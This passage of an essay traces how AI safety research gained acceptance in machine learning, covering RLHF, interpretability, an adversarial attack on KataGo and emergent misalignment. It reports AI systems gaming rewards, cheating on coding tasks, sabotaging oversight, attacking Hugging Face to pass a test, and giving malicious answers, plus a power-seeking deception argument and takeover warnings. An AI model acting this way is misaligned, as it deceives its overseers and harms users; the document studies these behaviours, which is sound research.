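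Supporters of the strategy can fairly cite this case, since the theorem did bring an outsider more credit. But the reviewer was already interested in AI safety, and the funder already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. The theorem raised their opinion of MIRI's research, which does not show that a theorem can persuade a sceptical field that the danger is real. The funder's other advisers were not won over, and on balance their opinions and arguments still left the funder sceptical of the research's value. The funder also said it would not normally make such a grant because of one review.

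In 2017, Dewey put the chance that a mature version of this kind of research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He gave this estimate partly because the research had attracted few strong advocates among AI researchers, even among thoughtful ones who cared about the problem. He considered whether MIRI's odd style and position outside academia could explain this. He believed these had obscured the merits of MIRI's work in the philosophy of decision-making, which most philosophers had ignored but a few who had studied it closely rated highly. But the AI reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them, which suggested to Dewey that they had understood the research and still weren't convinced.

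A short version of the logical induction paper appeared in 2017 at TARK, a small conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, rather than at one of the main ML conferences. At TARK in 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented a related theory of how reasoners with limited computing power should make decisions. Mainstream ML researchers have made little use of logical induction. The AI models that prove difficult theorems today came out of deep learning, and their developers did not need a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The theory has also not yet become a standard tool for understanding such systems, which MIRI could say was its goal, rather than building them.

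### An argument without a new result

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) took the opposite approach in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They submitted a safety argument to ML conferences in the field's language, without a new theorem or experiment. The paper argues that developers who train a very capable AI with today's methods could end up with one that deceives them and seeks power.

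The argument starts from the familiar problem that training rewards a model for behaviour its supervisors rate highly, which isn't always the behaviour they want. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. A model that knew it was in training and how people would check its work could find much subtler tricks. It might also develop goals of its own that carry over to situations its developers never tested. Since money, influence and freedom from correction help with almost any ambitious goal, such a model would have a reason to seek them, and to behave well until it had them.

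The authors already worked in the field: Richard Ngo at OpenAI, Lawrence Chan at Berkeley, and Sören Mindermann at Oxford and Mila, the Montreal institute. The paper's reception is therefore better evidence of how reviewers treat this kind of argument than of how they treat outsiders.

ICML rejected a paper by Richard Ngo and his coauthors in 2023. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum that exists to mock Less Wrong, quotes Ngo's complaint on Twitter. He wrote that ICML allowed position papers but had told them that their key concerns were too "speculative" and that the paper was unpublishable without more "objectively established technical work". The reviewers had reportedly liked the paper, but the chair overruled them. People on the forum were delighted by the rejection. One said that gatekeepers exist to keep the barbarians out, and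 another worried that the paper had got so far.

ICLR 2024 accepted it. Ngo had posted an earlier version of the argument online in 2022, titled *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*. In a comment under that post, he wrote that to his knowledge no major ML conference had previously accepted a general case for misaligned AI as a threat to human survival. He mentioned one partial forerunner, an ICML paper about agents that learn the wrong goal, but that paper had experiments.

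Between the two decisions, the authors revised the paper, leading researchers signed the statement on extinction that Krueger initiated, and the paper got new reviewers. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a change of reviewers alone can reverse a decision. One rejection and one acceptance aren't enough to determine which of these changes mattered. The authors did not need a technical achievement to get the argument published, though their employers and earlier work may have helped once people knew who they were.

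Publication is only the second grade of acceptance, and reviewers can accept a position paper without believing it. Even a reader who supported the project warned Ngo that a sceptical ML researcher would find parts of the 2022 version too easy to dismiss. This reader thought the weakest parts were the claims that AI systems would come to pursue large-scale goals and that such goals would lead them to seek power. A model with the goal of running one company well may not need to control the world. Without those claims, the paper describes faults that most engineers would expect to fix.

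Conferences have since made more room for arguments. In 2026 Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and Phil Hackemann, an independent researcher, won ICML's award for the best position paper, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026). They argued that companies and governments can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. So someone without an academic post can win one of the field's top honours with an argument, but their paper warned about what people do with AI today and gave existing examples.

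The special tracks may not suit an outsider who wants to present a result and an argument together. In 2025 NeurIPS turned away position papers that mainly argued for adopting the authors' own technical method, with benchmark scores as evidence, and said they belonged in the technical track. Someone with a new method and a warning might do better to write two papers, though blind review would hide the link between them.

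### Should safety researchers translate their ideas?

In 2023, Krueger urged safety researchers to write up their work properly and try to publish it at ML venues. He argued that they could reach people they had never met who might have useful expertise, and that progress in AI had made the field more willing to listen. To those who said they lacked the skills or the time, he suggested learning, hiring help, or having funders make grants conditional on work that people outside their circle could read. He also suspected that existing safety researchers benefited from not publishing, because newcomers had to come to them to work on the subject and more skilled competitors were less likely to show up.

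One researcher objected that writing for a conference could take up half or more of the time for solving problems, and that thousands of people were already funded to write such papers. He thought a blog post without jargon might reach just as many ML researchers for much less work, and said that neuroscientists knew his ideas well even though he had published no peer-reviewed papers in their field. Another commenter answered that few people network that well, and that newcomers without a doctorate need a record others can check. This commenter also thought reviewers would quickly demolish some forum research for repeating earlier work that the writers didn't know about.

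Several people rejected Krueger's suspicion about competition because anyone could follow a link and read the posts. One of them still agreed that more of the work should be published. The plan had been to do the research first and tell the world later, but time was running out.

Ngo once held a view like Krueger's but has largely abandoned it. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that the two communities used different basic concepts, and that trying to fit one set into the other wasted effort and sometimes made safety researchers more confused. For example, ML researchers used to think of an AI's goal as a reward function that a programmer wrote down. Telling an AI what to do in English didn't fit that definition, though most people now use AI this way. Ngo thinks the safety concepts prevailed in such cases because they described language models better.

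Ngo's main example of distortion is the term "goal misgeneralisation". In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training equally well, so nothing in the training made one correct and the other wrong. Ngo believes the deeper problem is that nobody has defined correct generalisation, and that the ML-friendly name hides this.

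Ngo now values his paper with Chan and Mindermann much less, because its main purpose was translation. He also blames Open Philanthropy, among others, for pushing safety researchers to engage with ML, which he calls a significant mistake. Open Philanthropy criticised MIRI in a 2016 review for having little contact with mainstream academia. Ngo grants that ML researchers are good at making people more precise and better informed about earlier work. He is less sure that his criticism applies to Owain Evans's research on "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that don't appear in the question. Putting that idea in ML terms seems to have helped Evans and others run useful experiments.

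One of Ngo's cases may count against the strategy of winning respect first. His impression is that Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, moved into alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. This followed a talk at OpenAI by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. If Ngo is right, an argument from someone with no famous ML result helped change what one of the field's leading researchers worked on. But this is Ngo's interpretation of Sutskever's motives, and most outsiders aren't invited to speak at OpenAI, as Cotra was.

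Sutskever's team then studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Ngo thought the project was too tied to ML's way of thinking to succeed. The commenter leogao recalled that the team had deliberately framed alignment in ML terms so that ML researchers could contribute, and agreed that this hadn't worked out.

Other responses to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* were less favourable to Ngo's position. He had praised people outside the main safety organisations who think of a language model as playing a character, or persona. Leogao called this work unfalsifiable and thought that ordinary safety research at companies did more good. Another commenter said researchers could run useful experiments on whether models scheme against their developers without first settling what "alignment" means. A third,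 who had been trying to bring ideas from cognitive science into alignment, reported that projects ended when they had no realistic way to reach an audience, so for this person failing to translate ideas was harmful too.

ML academics have had similar trouble explaining their ideas to safety advocates. Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement*, a record of a Twitter dispute, he complains that people on Less Wrong attacked the model as a failed solution to alignment, although he had repeatedly told them it was a language for describing alignment problems precisely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, answers that it had published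 more than 100 posts on the idea, and that Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, had publicly promoted it as much more than a language.

Chan, who knew both sides, thought Hadfield-Menell had a point. He remembered hearing the explanation around 2017 and regretted never writing it up, and he thought MIRI had treated the work uncharitably. A co-author's fame seems to have made it harder for readers to judge the mathematics separately from the claims around it. Hadfield-Menell had also explained himself mostly in person, a habit Krueger had complained about in safety researchers.

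The founders of *An alignment journal*, which is still in preparation, hope to give safety researchers careful review outside ML conferences. They plan to use language models to flag errors, find suitable reviewers and check reviewers' comments against the paper. This review could provide much of the precision Ngo valued, with less harm to the ideas. However, ML researchers who don't read safety forums may not read a specialist safety journal either.

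## Safety methods the field adopted: learning from human feedback and interpretability

ML researchers mostly ignored MIRI's theorems, but they adopted two other kinds of research that began largely as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, helped turn language models into chatbots. Mechanistic interpretability now has its own conference workshops and attracts many students. If good technical work can win acceptance for safety arguments in the field, it is most likely to have done so in these two areas.

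### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that tells a system how well it is doing. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For a task such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, and a system that maximises a slightly wrong one may do something its designers never wanted. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to Bostrom's and Russell's worries about machines whose goals differ from ours. The paper's solution was to let people watch the system and choose the behaviour they preferred.

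Three processes run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and supplies the predicted reward for the first process.

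The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as likely as possible. The reward model can score behaviour that no person has seen, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

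The researchers first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard method that had access to the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

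One failure illustrated the safety worry. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but people would not have liked. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever. The researchers fixed this by continuing to ask for comparisons during training. An engineer could treat the failure as a bug with a known fix without ever thinking about superintelligence.

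Most of the authors were insiders. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). Many earlier studies, which the paper lists, had used the basic idea of learning from people's ratings. The paper's contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning.

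This work did overcome some resistance. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017 most ML researchers he spoke to, and many safety researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The 2017 paper estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the minimum wage. These figures were a good answer to the doubt about cost, but had no bearing on whether AI was dangerous.

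### From robots to chatbots

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models, but a 2017 prototype was too weak to be worth scaling up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.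 The last two steps apply the 2017 method to text instead of video clips.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

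InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of pointing out that the premise was false. It also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Feedback training initially lowered the model's scores on some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and warn that developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. They removed most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. RLHF's success doesn't settle Ruthenis's doubt about a safety method that adds 10% to the cost, because RLHF added much less and gave developers a better product.

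### What the adopters accepted

Ouyang and colleagues gave developers two reasons to use RLHF, and a company could act on the first while ignoring the second. The first was that, for OpenAI's customers, RLHF improved a model more cheaply than making the model larger. The second was that it might prepare researchers to control superhuman AI. The paper cites Bostrom on that problem and describes RLHF as a building block for several proposed solutions, but concedes that work on present models doesn't directly address the difficulties that only superhuman systems would raise.

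Most adopters probably did so, as Krueger's recollections suggest, though nobody seems to have surveyed their motives. Christiano, in a comment on his 2023 post, argued that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without his work. The team's leader, John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models anyway after GPT-3's success. If so, the method's success in products didn't depend on the safety argument, even at the company where it was developed.

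The word "alignment" also gained a more modest meaning. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed those contractors. They did not claim to have captured human values. Researchers can work on alignment in this sense while dismissing concerns about extinction.

### Did RLHF mainly speed up products?

Some safety researchers thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous systems closer. Christiano disagreed, arguing that it is hard to study the deeper problems of alignment before someone has implemented the basic solutions, and hard to interest anyone in a flaw of RLHF that nobody has observed. More ambitious plans, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward model trained on expensive human judgements.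 He accepted that RLHF would not be enough for very capable AI, and said researchers shouldn't count every improvement to it as progress on alignment.

He thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because simpler methods such as imitation worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF before long. In a later footnote, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

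One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter also said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT spread because anyone could easily talk to it, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

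The InstructGPT results count somewhat against his claim about imitation. About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a clear advantage, but OpenAI might have narrowed it by paying for more examples to imitate, and it doesn't show whether users would have rejected a chatbot trained by imitation. We can't observe what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, so how much it affected the race remains a matter of judgement.

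Christiano's defence also weakens the case for the outsider's strategy. The more certain it is that others would have invented RLHF without him, the less his invention can have changed how the field treats safety.

### Christiano's warning

In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (transcribed in Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly 50% if developers took the fastest and easiest route, but he didn't expect them to take it and so hoped the real chance was much lower. He said any such number was a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophic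 loss of control within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

Part of his argument is about the kind of training he helped invent. Models that learn to get high scores increasingly cheat to get them, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He described AI agents that manipulated records and attacked the platform Hugging Face to do well on a security test. This somewhat resembles the endless rallies in Pong, except that these agents were attacking real computers.

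Journalists regularly mention RLHF when they introduce him. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits the technique with enabling modern chatbots, and Infobae and Wiblin also mention it. RLHF therefore seems to have helped him get heard. But he had also been head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Hinton introduced him to the audience, so it is impossible to say how much of the attention was due to RLHF.

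Christiano's argument seems to have changed less than his audience. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from how soon he expected them. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave AI a 15% chance of reaching a very advanced level by 2030. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning from a relative optimist is more informative than one from someone who has always expected disaster, regardless of what the speaker has invented.

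His career fits Hollander's advice to earn credit inside a group before dissenting from it. It is less encouraging for an outsider with one good result. Press attention doesn't show how many ML researchers believed him.

### How a small network learned to add

Mechanistic interpretability had a less conventional start. Chris Olah, who coined the name, has no university degree, though he was working at OpenAI when he first used the name publicly in 2020. He and his colleagues wanted to work out a trained network's algorithm from the numbers inside it, much as one might reverse-engineer a program without its source code. Many of the people who followed him had weaker ties to ML.

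*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the most complete results. Three of the five authors called themselves independent researchers, including Neel Nanda, who did most of the research. The other two were at Berkeley. But Nanda had good contacts, and he wrote that the work would never have happened without Olah's mentorship at Anthropic.

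They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that learned to add on a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is one full circuit of 113 plus 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right and most of the others wrong, so it appeared to have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly got nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

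Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. Imagine a clock hand that moves k/113 of a full turn at every step. After a steps its angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b, and then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

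sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the hand's position after a + b steps. Because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns, 150 steps leave the hand in the same place as 37. For each possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

One clock hand can't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps take the hand almost exactly once round. The network therefore combined five hands, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, because the hand points almost the opposite way. If all five hands counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

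The researchers had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network's weights and internal signals rose and fell in regular waves, as the rotations require. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, explained nearly all of the weights that turn the signals into answers. In 433 of the 512 artificial neurons, a single frequency accounted for most of the activity. The strongest evidence was that removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else made it perform better.

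This also explained the sudden jump. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation method until about pass 9,400. A training rule called weight decay, which favours small weights, then removed the memorised answers. Test scores jumped only in this last phase, when the method already existed. Someone measuring the five frequencies could have seen the new ability forming thousands of passes earlier.

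This matters for safety because dangerous abilities might also seem to emerge suddenly. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and their measures applied only to this task and to small networks.

Other researchers took up the problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some of them found different training settings could produce different mechanisms for the same sums, and it looks for what those mechanisms have in common. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows how two-layer networks learn the task from the start of training to the finished algorithm. Work led mainly by independent researchers had made modular addition a standard problem in the field, and people could study it without any interest in AI catastrophe.

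### Sparse autoencoders

Large language models are much harder to read, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as a programming term and a type of food. A popular way to separate these is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once.

Suppose x is the list of numbers inside the model at some point. The autoencoder calculates a much longer list of features f and uses it to reconstruct x:

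f = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = Cf + d

Training chooses A, b, C and d to make the following as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the features)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guess its meaning, and turn the feature up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In 2024 Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers about other things.

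In 2023, a team at Anthropic and a team outside the large companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, both introduced the method for language models. ICLR accepted the Cunningham team's paper. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) attributes the flurry of work that followed to Anthropic's results. Merton's theory of credit would predict this, though Anthropic also had more resources to develop and promote the idea.

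Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the method assumes a model's concepts combine by simple addition and are naturally sparse, and that checking whether a feature really causes a behaviour takes a lot of resources. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by then led by Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests unlike those in training. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Later that year, the publication Transformer reported that the company was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Nanda, one of the newcomers who had helped make the subject respectable, was now among those questioning its more ambitious goals.

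### From blogs to conferences

Olah's OpenAI group published its first work as a series of articles in Distill, an online journal, between March 2020 and April 2021. Distill had tried to attract newcomers to interpretability and ease the pressure to publish quickly, according to *Reshaping the AI Industry*, but by 2022 it was on hiatus and may have failed. Members of the group moved to Anthropic and continued publishing on their own website.

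Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only meetings. Some safety researchers opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more powerful AI. Then more of the work began to appear at academic conferences, and in 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on the subject.

This brought the newcomers into contact with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers had been looking inside neural language models since at least 2016, and their interpretability workshop, BlackBoxNLP, had been popular since it began in 2018. Olah had chosen the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his approach from a common method in computer vision, which highlights the pixels that influence a network's decision. His approach was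 new in vision, but when his followers turned to language models around 2021, NLP researchers already had similar goals and used many of the same methods.

NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, said that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Activation patching copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Nanda's popular guide traced this technique to a 2022 paper, though two papers had used it on neural networks in 2020. Many NLP researchers were also unaware of work appearing on forums they never read.

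The new community gained ground anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, and give practical reasons for this. Students wanted to study the subject, and student societies that discussed extinction risk offered free pizza. Charities connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much safety work, had also given millions of dollars in grants. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, disagrees, reporting that academics had not broadly adopted the label.

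These incentives make interpretability a weaker example of technical achievement winning acceptance. Results such as Nanda's gave people something to build on, but money and enthusiastic students would have attracted researchers to weaker ideas too. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Many of the newcomers came because they feared that language models threatened human survival, but NLP researchers could join them without sharing that fear. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that some of the money may disappear if safety researchers lose interest, but that other researchers will carry on out of curiosity.

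### Does partial understanding cause unease?

Nobody seems to have directly tested Olah's hypothesis that understanding part of a model would make the rest look alarming. Something similar has happened among interpretability researchers, for whom a partial explanation made it easier to see what was missing. Olah's colleagues at Anthropic found "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence such as ABABA by looking for an earlier A and copying what came next. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that some researchers have since proposed a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to follow the whole path from input to output. By that standard, the account of induction heads leaves out how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how it makes its final prediction. But these researchers already cared about understanding models, and a gap in an explanation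 may bother them for scientific reasons alone.

The people who build and release AI systems show much less sign of unease. Companies kept releasing models that nobody could fully explain, and Google DeepMind scaled back some of its attempts to explain them because the work was difficult. The hypothesis may still be right, because the most complete explanations so far are of tiny networks, and a developer can easily think that a network that does clock arithmetic has little in common with a chatbot. A fairer test would show some developers a convincing explanation of one part of a large model, show others only the model's benchmark scores, and ask both groups what they would want to know before releasing it.

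## Demonstrations and measurements from outside the large laboratories

Nanda's account of a network that adds by rotation was good science but not evidence that AI is dangerous. Other researchers outside the large companies have produced results that support part of a safety argument and that readers can check without trusting the author. Three of the best known are an attack on a Go program, a chatbot that began giving malicious answers after training on bad code, and a measure of the length of tasks an AI model can complete.

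### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, which might have exposed and corrected its serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether it had by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

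The adversary started with no knowledge of the game and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first version tricked KataGo into ending games too early, which worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The researchers added a rule to block the trick and trained a new adversary.

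This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an ordinary KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

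Most of the team worked at MIT, Berkeley or Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, and Stuart Russell was a co-author, so they were already part of the ML field. ICML published the paper in 2023. But their standing had little effect on whether people believed them, because KataGo's creator, David Wu, confirmed the attack and Go players reproduced it against several other programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after it was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the improved program.

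Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then studied three defences. KataGo's developers were already using the first, extra practice on dangerous positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, the researchers built a Go program with a different type of network. New adversaries beat the first two defences in 91% and 81% of games, using at most 6% as much computation as their victims, although both adversaries won less often when the victim looked further ahead. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) reports a 78% win rate against the third.

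The article also quotes two people outside the team. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the work some of the strongest evidence yet that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as desired. Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

It was reasonable to expect such a skilled system to be reliable, so the attack was more informative than a predictable failure. But it supports only one step of the safety argument, that a very capable system can have a hidden flaw an opponent can exploit. KataGo was not pursuing a goal its developers didn't want. Wang and colleagues also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. ML researchers had known for years that slightly altered images could fool image classifiers, so they could see the attack as a striking new case of a familiar problem.

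### Emergent misalignment

The second result, about a model's apparent motives, came from Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that Owain Evans founded after leaving Oxford in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit were studying whether models can describe their own habits. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. The examples did not label the code as insecure.

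When Betley and colleagues asked the trained model to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40. Its answers to ordinary questions included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user tired of her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a short list of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

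Several comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained to accept harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so the effect was not simply a loss of the habit of refusing. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced malicious answers.

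Nature published the study on 14 January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Nature Asia's press notice (2026) confirms the rate of about 20%, compared with 0% for the original model. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) that the rate reached about 50% in some newer models.

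The large laboratories took up the finding quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in every area made the model broadly malicious, while correct advice did not. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

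The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal signals before and after the bad training. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important one was active on texts associated with toxic characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the retrained models. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour from a model trained on insecure code.

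It is less clear how often ordinary training would cause the problem. When the OpenAI team trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat before training it on programming tasks, and also reported deception and sabotage, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

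University researchers have also continued this work. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by amplifying single features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal signals before harmful training partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterward.

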